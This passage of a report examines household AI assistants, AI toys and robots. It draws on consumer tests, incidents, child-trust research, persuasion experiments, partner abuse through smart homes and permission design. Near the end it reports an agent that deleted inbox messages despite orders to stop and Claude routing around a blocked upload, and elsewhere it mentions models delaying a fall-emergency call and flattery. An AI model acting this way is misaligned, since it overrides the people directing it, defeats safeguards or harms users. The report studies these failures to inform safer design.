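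Daily Voice reports that the Ropet took photos of a researcher even in Minor Mode, a setting that its maker claims prevents new photos. A parent who relied on that setting would have had a false sense of control, which is arguably worse than having no setting.

As in 2025, the people who heard these answers were adult researchers. Some children may have heard similar answers outside the tests, but PIRG's results don't show how many.

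Only some of the makers' fixes worked. Kumma and Miko 3 both did better than in 2025. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025, after its bunny gave sexually explicit answers in an additional round of PIRG tests, but the bunny gave such answers again in 2026. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reports that the earlier round covered four toys costing between $100 and $200.

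After PIRG shared its 2026 findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed online listings for the toys it had criticised. Amazon said in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that it had removed some products to review the claims. Removing listings does not protect children who already have the toys, so a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales, warn existing owners and offer refunds. California has banned toys with built-in chatbots, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*.

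The two annual rounds of tests can't show whether AI toys are getting safer. One of three fully tested toys was sexually explicit in 2025, and two of seven were in 2026. Even if the seven were a random sample, the share of all AI toys that are sexually explicit could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, so PIRG has never tested most of them. Better evidence of progress is that some toys improved after PIRG exposed specific faults in them.

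In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reached a harsher overall verdict, rating the risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after the organisation tested three of them, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu. The rating covers several kinds of risk, including privacy and emotional attachment, so it doesn't show how often the toys gave dangerous answers.

### A question taken for a crisis

A toy's safeguards can also react to a danger that isn't there. In early November 2026, the BBC reported on its tests of two AI toys. One was My Baby Bunny, a plush toy that sells in Britain for about £75 and is marketed for children aged three and up.

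NDTV's *AI Toy For Children Makes Chilling 'Killing You' Remark When Stress Tested* describes an exchange between the toy and the BBC journalist Nicola Bryan. When she asked how babies were made, the toy gave a simple biological answer. It also explained what sperm was, but refused to say how sperm meets the egg. When she then asked what "sexual" meant, it replied, "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with killing you." It told her to call the emergency services or find a trusted adult, and to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself.

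The toy apparently mistook a question about a word for a sign that the user was suicidal. Apart from the garbled second sentence, its advice would have been sensible in a real crisis, but it could frighten a curious three-year-old.

Only Bryan heard it. When she explained that she hadn't mentioned self-harm, the toy apologised, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'*. Under the British robotics principles of 2010, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, but the BBC couldn't identify the toy's maker, so no correction by the maker followed in these accounts.

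The BBC also lent both toys to a family with three young children for a week. According to N1's Croatian report *Pitali su AI igračku za trogodišnjake što znači jedna riječ*, the parents noticed no worrying answers but complained that one toy talked too much and the other took too long to reply. One week with one family doesn't prove the toys safe, but it is closer to ordinary use than a journalist's list of sensitive questions.

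Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* places the toy's remark after the question about babies, which makes the mistake look even stranger than it was. IBTimes UK treats My Baby Bunny and "Doubao" as two toys, while NDTV and N1 describe them as one toy with two names, so anyone counting incidents from news stories could easily count this one twice.

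### Failures on the maker's side

In several other cases, the AI worked roughly as its makers intended, and the problem came from how a company handled data, changed a product or secured its servers.

In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the data when parents asked. The commission said Amazon had used such recordings to improve Alexa's understanding of speech. The affected families lost control over records of their children's voices but suffered no physical injury. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts, and stop improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete.

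In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of a few Echo models process their requests on the device without sending recordings to Amazon's servers. Amazon linked the decision to new generative AI features that need the computing power of its servers. Owners who had chosen the setting for privacy lost one way of limiting the assistant, and they couldn't refuse the update without giving up voice control. They could still choose to have recordings deleted after processing, but they had to trust Amazon to do it.

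On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, cut off many online services for hours. Alexa and Ring cameras stopped responding for many customers, and some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected mattress covers couldn't change the temperature of their beds. The fault began in software that manages network addresses, not in AI. For most households the harm was inconvenience or a bad night's sleep, though a failed camera or alarm could be much more serious for someone living alone. Eight Sleep then added Bluetooth control for use during outages.

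In February 2026, the technology site The Verge reported that an engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, had gained access to thousands of other people's robot vacuums while trying to steer his own with a game controller. The vacuums, made by the Chinese company DJI, had cameras and mapped the rooms they cleaned. Azdoufal had used an AI coding tool to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, but he got access to the others because of an ordinary flaw in the servers, which didn't properly check whose vacuum he was asking for. DJI fixed the flaw after he reported it. The owners had done nothing wrong and had no practical way of noticing that a stranger had access.

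The vacuum case suggests that burglars and snoops may not need prompt injection. It also shows that an owner's permissions offer little protection if the company's server doesn't enforce them. None of these four failures required an assistant with goals of its own, and a perfectly obedient language model would not have prevented any of them.

### Two humanoids in public

A robot's failures can hurt people directly. In June 2026, a video showed a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child in the chest at a public event. The robot was apparently a Unitree G1, a Chinese model that weighs about 35 kilograms, slightly more than NEO.

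A video of a robot kicking a child can't establish the AI's role. The robot's software may have chosen the movement, a person may have been steering, or the robot may have been repeating a rehearsed routine when the child came too close. Better sensing might prevent the software from choosing such a movement, and a barrier would be enough to keep a child away from a rehearsed routine. The robot hit the child, but a short clip is poor evidence of whether it caused an injury. Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, called for keeping robots away from people until they are completely safe. No household machine meets that standard, but keeping children out of reach of a moving humanoid is a reasonable precaution.

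The other incident happened at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. According to an opinion column in Mint, a humanoid robot lost its remote connection during a live demonstration, fell on its back and began thrashing. Staff had to pin it down before they could switch it off.

The immediate cause seems to have been the lost connection, not a decision by the AI. The robot was hard to switch off, but there is no sign in the account that it was protecting a goal, as Russell's coffee robot would. Someone standing next to it could be hurt either way. The column's writer, Mala Bhargava, mentions no injury and no later change to the robot, but calls for an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors without needing the internet.

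Neither incident happened in a home. In some ways a home would be safer, because a robot carrying laundry does not need to make the energetic movements that draw a crowd. But the Beijing robot had trained staff around it. A parent alone in a narrow kitchen would find it much harder to hold down a flailing machine, and an older person might not be able to.

These two cases justify testing what a household robot does when it loses its connection or a child runs towards it. But they don't show how likely either failure is with NEO, because it has a different body, software and job.

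### What injury figures leave out

Hospital records start with injured people, so they include injuries that no journalist would cover. US emergency rooms treated an estimated 180,900 children aged 14 and under for toy-related injuries in 2024, according to federal data cited by ConsumerAffairs. This was the highest number since 2017.

The figure covers all toys, with no separate count for AI toys. It is also from the year before PIRG first tested AI toys, when few homes had one. ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing* reports that toy-related emergency visits have risen every year since 2020. AI toys are unlikely to explain much of that rise, which began well before they were common. Murray and colleagues point out that some families may have avoided hospitals during the pandemic, which would make the 2020 and 2021 numbers unusually low.

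Murray and colleagues note that emergency-room figures also leave out children who see a family doctor or need no treatment. Some of the injuries in those figures come from misuse rather than a fault in the toy.

A more serious gap for AI toys is that hospitals mostly record what physically injured the patient. If a toy explained how to light a match and a child burned a hand trying it, the hospital would probably record a burn from a match, and staff would learn about the toy only if somebody mentioned it. If the girl in the Alexa case had touched the coin to the prongs, the record might have described an electric shock from a charger. Toy injury figures would also leave out an older person who trips over a robot vacuum or misses a dose of medicine because a speaker gave the wrong time.

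AI incident databases are more likely to record the assistant's role. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a public collection that relies mainly on news reports that readers submit and editors check. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. Both can help people find similar failures in different products, which may help designers avoid repeating them.

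These databases reflect what the press chooses to cover. Reporters are more likely to write about a teddy bear that talks about killing than about a heater that an assistant leaves on in an empty room. A family may not know about a failure, as with the robot vacuums, or may prefer not to tell anyone, especially when one member of the household used the assistant to watch another. A rise in the number of entries can mean that assistants are failing more often, that more people own them, or that journalists have become more interested.

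### Why cases give no rate

A well-documented case, like a failure in a test, shows only that something can happen. Estimating how often it happens requires knowing both the number of failures and the amount of use. News reports cover some of the failures but almost never include the amount of use.

Miko's sales figure helps estimate how much its products are used, but not how often they fail. The company claims to have sold more than 700,000 units, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted on SoylentNews. If all of them are still in use and each has one conversation a day, that makes about 255 million conversations a year. Dangerous advice in one conversation per million would mean about 255 cases a year, while a rate of one in ten thousand would mean about 25,500. In either case, the public might hear of only one or two, so the same few news stories are compatible with rates that differ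 a hundredfold.

The first of these rates could lead people to call these assistants either safe or dangerous. It would be very good for a single toy, since a child who used it every day for three years would have about a 1 in 900 chance of ever hearing dangerous advice. Across all the toys, though, some child would still hear such advice on most days of the year.

Tests by consumer groups don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use either, because the testers are looking for failures. PIRG's researchers spent up to an hour steering toys towards topics that most children would never raise. This is a good way to find weak safeguards before a child does, but the share of toys that fail these tests isn't the share of children who will hear something harmful.

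An absence of reported injuries would also be weak evidence that humanoids are safe at home, because so few families have lived with one. Suppose 1,000 households each kept a humanoid for a year and nobody was seriously injured. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 serious injuries per 1,000 robots a year. In a country with a million robots, that would be 3,000 serious injuries a year.

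Makers can best work out how often failures and accidents actually happen. They know how many devices are active, they receive the complaints, and many keep logs of what their assistants said and did. They have little commercial reason to publish the results, particularly if a competitor doesn't.

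## How assistants affect the people in a family

An assistant can also change a family without malfunctioning or hurting anyone. A child may start taking questions to the speaker instead of a parent, or a husband may start checking the doorbell camera to see when his wife gets home. News reports and hospital records rarely capture these changes, so researchers study them by interviewing families, running experiments with children and putting assistants in people's homes.

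Trials in homes are often short. For *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families hosted a social robot for about a week. They received $50 if the robot was on and ready to interact at some point on at least three days. For *ELLA* (2026), researchers put a storytelling robot in the homes of ten children, partly to test whether it could help them learn four words their parents had chosen. The researchers checked every story and every prepared question beforehand, which a company can't do for an assistant that generates its answers during the conversation.

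A week is long enough to see whether a child likes a robot, but too short to show whether that interest will outlast the novelty or whether the robot affects the child's friendships.

### What children think an assistant is

Most children of primary-school age seem to know that an assistant isn't alive. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) introduced 37 children aged 6 to 10 to a human teacher and a "SmartBot" that represented AI. About 95% of the children said the SmartBot wasn't alive, but they disagreed about whether it had feelings or could think for itself.

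Knowing this didn't help the children recognise AI's work. The researchers showed them 128 short texts and pictures, half of them AI-generated, and asked who had made each one. The children were right 49% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. A comparison group of 49 adults did only somewhat better, at 59%.

Children who used more technology at home did worse on this test. This is only a correlation in a small group, and almost half of the families earned more than $125,000 a year. The measure of technology use also counted televisions and game consoles, so the result is weak evidence about voice assistants in particular.

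Adults may see voice assistants much as children do. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, researchers asked children and adults whether Alexa seemed like a real person. They found no clear difference between the two groups' answers, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference.

### When children trust it over a person

Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested 310 children aged 4 to 6 in two experiments over video calls. They asked each child who could best help with questions such as how fish breathe underwater. Children chose between a voice assistant and another child in one experiment, and between a voice assistant and a teacher in the other.

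The children then heard one explanation from the assistant and one from another source. One explanation was informative and the other was circular, such as saying that lights turn on because somebody turns on the switch. Most children preferred to ask the assistant, and most preferred its explanations, even when the other source was a teacher.

Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. Their experiment with another child supports this, but their experiment with a teacher supports it less clearly. When the teacher gave the better explanations, children no longer rated the assistant as better at answering science questions. Six-year-olds also favored the teacher more than four-year-olds did, so some of children's trust in assistants may fade as they spend time at school.

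The comparison also favoured the assistant, because each child heard about the assistant he or she knew best, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. A circular explanation of rain is useless but harmless. The experiments don't show whether a child would believe Alexa over a parent about touching a plug, but they make it harder to assume that no sensible child would try the penny challenge of 2021.

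Parents may be able to influence how much children trust assistants. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites earlier research in which children judged assistants such as Alexa mainly by how competent and predictable they seemed. Their trust changed most when they learned where an assistant got its information.

How much these effects matter depends on how often children talk to assistants, and estimates vary widely. Langer and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of children aged 6 to 9 spoke to their smart speaker every day. Haber and colleagues cite one in which about 21% of caregivers said children used a speaker at least a few times a week. Differences in the children's ages may explain part of the gap.

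### What children tell it

Children seem to ask ordinary smart speakers mostly for facts. Haber and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave Alexa speakers to 18 families with children aged 5 and 6. Of the children's questions, 24% were about science and technology, 18% about practical matters such as the weather, and only 9% about personal information.

Toys that present themselves as friends may draw out more emotion from children. The University of Cambridge's March 2026 *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes researchers filming 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, Curio's AI soft toy. Children hugged it, kissed it and said they loved it. When a five-year-old said this, the toy replied with a "friendly reminder" to follow its guidelines. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad," the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little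 bot" and suggested talking about something else.

Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said the affection might just reflect children's vivid imaginations. Her main worry was that a child might tell the toy about a problem instead of telling an adult, and then get comfort from neither. This could happen even if the toy never said anything as alarming as those in the consumer tests did.

Gabbo was also bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It struggled when several people played together, too. Both kinds of play are important in early childhood, so a toy that displaced them could plausibly hold a child back. But the researchers watched children play at a centre and didn't follow their development. They kept the study small so that they could observe the play in detail, and it is better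 evidence of how such conversations go wrong than of how they affect a child.

For teenagers, the concern is that the assistant may be too easy to talk to. Anne Maheux told Axios that AI can remove some of the friction through which teenagers learn to deal with conflict and other people, at an age when they are especially sensitive to these experiences. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require following teenagers for years.

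An assistant could also help a child by helping the parent. *PACEE* (2025) describes an assistant that coaches parents through conversations about emotions. In a test with 16 parent-child pairs, parents and children engaged more with each other and had deeper conversations. But the test took place in a laboratory with Chinese families, and most of the parents were mothers. The researchers also couldn't fully separate the effect of their design from that of the language model it used.

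### How an assistant could steer people

An assistant without access to locks or money can still influence what people believe, buy and do through flattery, selective advice, advertising or emotional attachment.

Language models can learn to flatter because developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. If a husband and wife quarrel and each tells an assistant only their own side, an assistant that tends to agree could leave both more certain that they were right.

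An assistant can give selective advice without saying anything false. A smart speaker usually reads out one result where a search engine would show a page of them, so a person who asks it for a good dishwasher may hear about only one model. With advertising, a company pays for that model to be its own. A household assistant may also have information on when the old dishwasher broke down, how much the family spends and who decides what to buy.

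People who become attached to an assistant could be less critical of its advice, and some companies are trying to create that attachment. Mint describes the Familiar, a soft, furry, dog-sized robot from one of the Roomba's creators. It is supposed to form intimate bonds with the household while it walks from room to room and logs information about its owners. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios, OpenAI's first device will be a speaker meant as a "humanlike AI companion that lives in the home."

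These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they change decisions in ordinary families. Researchers have much better measurements of how well AI can persuade people when instructed to, which is a related ability.

### The UK persuasion experiments

In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

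The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions, compared with a neutral chat about something else.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | Extra shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
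| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half. When limited to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

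The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. So when a family relies on an assistant for advice about health or money, feeling well informed is a poor guide to whether the advice is true.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

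### From a paid chat to a kitchen

The experiments differ from life at home. The participants were adults who had agreed to take part for pay, and they typed about politics to a chat partner they didn't know. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, whereas someone who asks a speaker for a recipe isn't taking part in a debate.

A voice assistant would also lose some of the AI's main advantage. Reading out a 294-word reply at an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute would take about two minutes, and most people would interrupt long before the end. But even the slowed-down AI shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, so a voice assistant that gave short replies could still do harm.

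A home assistant could also be more persuasive because it may know the family well and can return to the same subject every day. The effect of one conversation fades over several months, but repeated conversations might keep renewing it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question open. They also point out that relationships can make messages unusually effective, though they were writing about friends and doctors, not machines.

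The experiments show that current AI can persuade strangers in text when instructed to, but not that household assistants are doing so. Such an instruction would most likely come from someone at the company that runs the assistant, and the most obvious reason would be to sell something. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro on AI that persuades people to make purchases. This is closer to what a family might encounter than an argument about British policy.

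### Attachment and dependence

Some people already confide in their smart speakers. Axios mentions a New Yorker profile of an Ohio mother who confided in an increasingly conversational Alexa, while one of her teenage daughters regularly talked to ChatGPT. This single example doesn't show whether such conversations are good for the people who have them.

In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT, some with voice and some with text only, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

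But the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial can't show that heavy use made anyone lonely. Lonely people may have talked to it more. They also used it on a phone or computer, and a kitchen device that starts conversations might have a stronger effect or might just annoy people.

When people love and depend on a device, its maker also gains power over them. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Some parents posted videos of their children crying at the news.

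### How an account holder can use a home against a partner

An assistant can also give one member of a family power over another. In *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?*, Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf (2025) review research on setting up devices, installing apps and keeping everything updated, which they call digital housekeeping. Whoever does this work also tends to decide how warm the living room is and who can open the front door. They note that this person is often the husband or father.

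An account holder who wants to abuse this position doesn't have to break into anything:

- To watch someone, he can open the cameras, read the history of spoken requests or check when the front door opened.
- To lock someone out, he can change a door code or remove her phone from the account.
- To harass someone, he can switch off the heating or ring the doorbell from another city.

In 2018, The New York Times described all three kinds of abuse after more than 30 interviews with victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner kept switching off by itself, and another found that the code for her front door changed every day. An account holder who has moved out can keep doing this because the login still works. The victim may sound confused or paranoid when she explains this to the police.

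Abusers can also use other devices to spy on a partner. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an abuser might use the home router to monitor a partner's phone. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) calls spying on a partner the most common form of domestic abuse through technology. It cites a survey of online shops that found over 2,000 devices suitable for such spying, many openly advertised for it.

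That number is a count of products, not victims. Refuge, a British charity, reported that 72% of the women who used its services in 2019 had experienced abuse through technology. But these women had already sought help for abuse, and the figure includes abuse through phones and social media as well as household devices. The rate of partner abuse through household assistants is therefore unknown.

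Language models may make it easier for abusers to monitor their partners at home. Google and Amazon now let some camera subscribers search their recordings by typing a question in ordinary language, so a jealous partner could learn who had visited without watching hours of video. No study cited here has measured whether abusers use the feature this way.

People who work in a home are exposed too. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) examines how domestic workers in Britain see AI-driven home devices. Its title compares the cameras to the all-seeing eye in *The Lord of the Rings*. A nanny or cleaner who objects to a camera risks an argument with her employer.

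Most households are not abusive, and Martens and colleagues also give evidence against assuming the worst. In many of the homes in a 2023 study by Aagaard, everyone who wanted control over the household's devices had it. In some homes, the devices also changed who was interested in particular chores, and so who did them. The shared control is reassuring about ordinary couples, but less so about abusive ones, because someone who is afraid of her partner may not say she wants control. Separate accounts for each adult would help only if the person in charge agreed to set them up.

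### Parents who monitor their children

Monitoring a child is different from monitoring an adult, because parents have a duty to protect their children and a three-year-old can't manage a speaker's settings. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (Wen, Liu and Yao, 2025) cites research in which parental control apps reduced children's exposure to inappropriate content when parents used them well. It also cites studies in which excessive monitoring strained the relationship and children found ways around it. Parents worried mostly about strangers, while children worried about privacy from their own family.

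Age seems to matter a lot. Martens and colleagues describe early research in which young children often valued being in touch with their parents this way. The researchers also distinguish feeling in control from being in control. A parent who can see a child's location on a map may feel much calmer without the child being any safer.

### What 13 families would hand to an assistant

Wen and colleagues also asked families what they wanted. They recruited 13 parents in the United States, each with one child aged 13 to 15. They interviewed parent and child separately for 20 minutes each, and a week later brought them together for a two-hour session to design imaginary AI agents for their home.

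Dangers came up as the families talked about emails, homework and chores, even though nobody had to invent a safety robot. The researchers found 26 discussions of dangers and sorted them under three roles: a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist.

| Safety task | Role | Families who discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice cyberbullying and support the child | Therapist | 6 |
| Watch for medical emergencies and manage medicines | Manager | 5 |
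| Teach safe driving | Tutor | 4 |
| Notice hazards such as a stove left on | Manager | 3 |
| Advise a child privately about explicit images | Therapist | 3 |
| Screen messages and sellers for scams | Manager | 2 |
| Limit screen time | Manager | 1 |
| Tell parents about a child buying alcohol | Manager | 1 |
| Teach children to recognise fake news | Tutor | 1 |

AI systems do some of the most popular tasks badly. Five families wanted help with medical problems, but none of the systems in the *PromptShield Home* tests called for help after a real fall. One 15-year-old girl wondered whether a friend who was coughing up blood could ask an AI if that was all right. An assistant would be useful if it told the friend to call a doctor at once, but it could waste valuable time if it started a conversation about the symptom.

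The teenagers were generally more trusting than their parents. A 13-year-old boy said AI wouldn't judge him, but he also called the idea of an AI "talking buddy" stupid. One mother could see uses for advanced AI but called it creepy and invasive. Several teenagers wanted to discuss a problem with the AI first and then tell their parents in their own way. Their parents largely accepted this, as long as the family still talked face to face and made the final decisions itself.

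Families also wanted limits on what one agent could tell another. A father argued that something his daughter told the therapist agent shouldn't automatically reach the household manager. Wen and colleagues therefore propose that the agents keep separate memories and share nothing without the child's consent. But in their design, parents still set the rules for when the therapist must tell them something, so a teenager who confided in it would be relying on rules that her parents could change.

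These agents were imaginary, so they never misheard anyone or sent a false alarm. The researchers also sorted tasks into the three roles themselves, sometimes when a family hadn't named any agent, which weakens their conclusion that families prefer several agents to one. All the children were in their early or mid teens, and the families were mostly white and fairly well off. The interviews are useful for learning what families might ask for and where parents and children might disagree, but they can't show whether an assistant would make any of these families safer.

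### What assistants do for older and disabled people

Even a simple voice speaker can restore some control to someone who can't easily reach a light switch. They can turn on a lamp, call their son or check the time without waiting for a carer. This benefit is easy to observe and hardly needs a trial, but it is much harder to establish whether assistants also make people less lonely or let them live at home for longer.

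*Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* reviews research on speakers as a way to reduce loneliness, support carers and help people stay in their own homes. It also raises concerns about privacy and emotional dependence. Part of the review maps which keywords appear together in published papers. This mapping can show that researchers are interested in smart speakers and loneliness, but not how much the speakers reduce loneliness.

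Some of the most impressive claims come from programmes with no comparison group. New York State's Office for the Aging gave ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion, to hundreds of older residents and announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" in 2023. Without comparing them to similar people who didn't get one, it's impossible to know how much of the reduction came from the device. Residents may also have felt less lonely because somebody had visited, set it up and asked how they were.

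A much more rigorous test involved Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and other Australian researchers studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. For ten weeks, some homes used the working seal, some used it with its robotic features switched off, and some continued their usual care.

Residents given the working robotic seal talked to it and looked at it more than residents given the switched-off one did. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care. But the working seal did no better than the switched-off one on mood or agitation, and the three groups didn't differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. Much of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold. A household assistant that talks is a very different product, but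 a trial of one should also compare it with a cheap alternative, such as a regular phone call.

Some work on speech is also promising. *From chat to change*, a paper on daily living skills in autism, describes ASPECT, an Alexa-based program that lets children practise repeating words at home, with less pressure than in a clinic. The program recognised their attempts about as accurately as a therapist did. According to the paper, speech recognition still limits such programs in practice, and therapists need to adapt the vocabulary to each child. Even if a speaker works well for most of a family, it may therefore work less well for the person who needs it most.

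Older people often depend on relatives for their safety at home, and those relatives may use the same devices to check on them. Martens and colleagues write that such monitoring can help people live independently for longer if it respects their dignity and privacy. But a daughter who sets up a speaker and a camera for her mother usually holds the account. She can see when her mother gets up, who visits and whether she has taken her pills, while her mother just uses the speaker to control the lights and the radio. If the mother's memory is failing, she may have agreed to the monitoring but forgotten that the camera is there.

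## Design features that keep an assistant under human direction

Telling an assistant how to behave is the least dependable way to control it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was just more text for a language model to interpret. More dependable controls are outside the model, in ordinary software or the device itself, so they still work when the model is wrong.

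### Permissions that are narrow and easy to cancel

Permissions limit what an assistant can do, regardless of the instructions it later receives. If an assistant has no access to the front door lock, it cannot open the door in response to a misheard request, a line in a film or a calendar invitation containing malicious instructions.

Home Assistant, the free program from the Oregon State trial, manages this access with a list. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that its own voice assistant, Assist, can control only the devices that somebody has "exposed" to it, a limit meant to stop people from accidentally operating locks and garage doors by voice. The account holder opens the list in the settings, picks a device and selects which of Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa may use it. A family could let all three control the lamps but none control the lock.

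According to Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, a language model that uses Home Assistant's standard connection can reach only devices on the list of exposed devices and can't do administrative tasks.

It is less clear what is on the list at the start. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* states that the voice assistant can reach nothing until the owner allows it, but some owners report otherwise. In the forum thread *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, a user with more than 6,000 entities (the separate switches and readings that devices provide) complained that every new device joined the list automatically. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood expected neither door lock to be on the list but found one there. These owners may have had an older version or unusual settings, and a few complaints don't show how common the problem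 is. It is still worth checking the list after adding a lock.

Permissions can also be broader than they look. Home Assistant turns scripts, which are saved series of steps, into tools that a language model can run. A "welcome home" script that unlocks the door could therefore let the assistant unlock it even without permission to use the lock itself. Permission to use a lock may also cover both locking and unlocking, although unlocking is much riskier.

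People tend to widen permissions when questions annoy them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A family tired of an assistant's questions about the blinds might do the same. Permissions that expire after a month unless somebody renews them would help.

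Even a narrow permission doesn't keep an assistant to its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents can stay within their permissions and still do more than anyone asked. An assistant with access to the heating can turn it up when someone only asked what the temperature was.

### Rules for running, asking and blocking

Designers can set a rule for whether an assistant carries out an action within its permissions, asks first or refuses. The rule should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Turning on a lamp does little harm and takes a second to undo, so the assistant can do it without asking. It should get approval before buying something or unlocking a door. It should not be able to disable a smoke alarm at all, so anyone who wants to disable one has to do it by hand.

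It makes more sense to sort actions by risk than to sort devices. Turning an oven off is usually safe, but turning it on in an empty kitchen isn't. The risk of an action can also change with the circumstances. Turning off a heater is harmless in July but not on a January night with a newborn in the room.

A good rule also covers cases where the model gives no usable answer. In the *PromptShield Home* tests, Zhang and colleagues treated any invalid output as a request to ask the user, so a garbled answer could never open a door. But refusing to act isn't always safe. The models in those tests blocked or delayed the call for help after a real fall. In emergencies, it is better for the assistant to act unless stopped. For example, it could announce that it will call a relative in 30 seconds and let the person cancel.

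Some assistants are designed to ask the user when a request is ambiguous. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home benchmark, instructs the model to act if only one reading of a request makes sense and otherwise to ask one clarifying question. It also instructs the model not to assume that a request applies to every device of a type. These rules would prevent many ordinary mistakes, but "unlock the front door" is clear, so an assistant following them would unlock it even if a child said it to please a stranger outside. An assistant should therefore check both whether it understood the request and whether the action is risky.

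A person or program also has to classify the actions. Yan tested a language model that read descriptions of software tools and assigned them to categories such as spending money or deleting things. In a simulation, a rule forbidding a category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. When the software sent uncertain cases to the user, the share of missed tools fell to 11%, but needless interruptions rose to 7%.

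A household has one oven and a few locks, so an adult can sort the risky actions from the safe ones by hand in a few minutes. This is harder for shopping and email agents because they use many outside services, which can change.

An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to do this, which is often useful but can defeat the purpose of the refusal. Anthropic reports that when an upload to one of its internal drives failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automatic check stopped it. A household agent that couldn't open the front door might try the garage, so the rule should forbid letting people in through any door.

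### People who stop reading the questions

Requiring approval protects a family only if the person approving still reads each request. Most research on approval fatigue, the tendency to agree automatically after too many requests, comes from programming, where people already get dozens of permission requests a day from AI agents.

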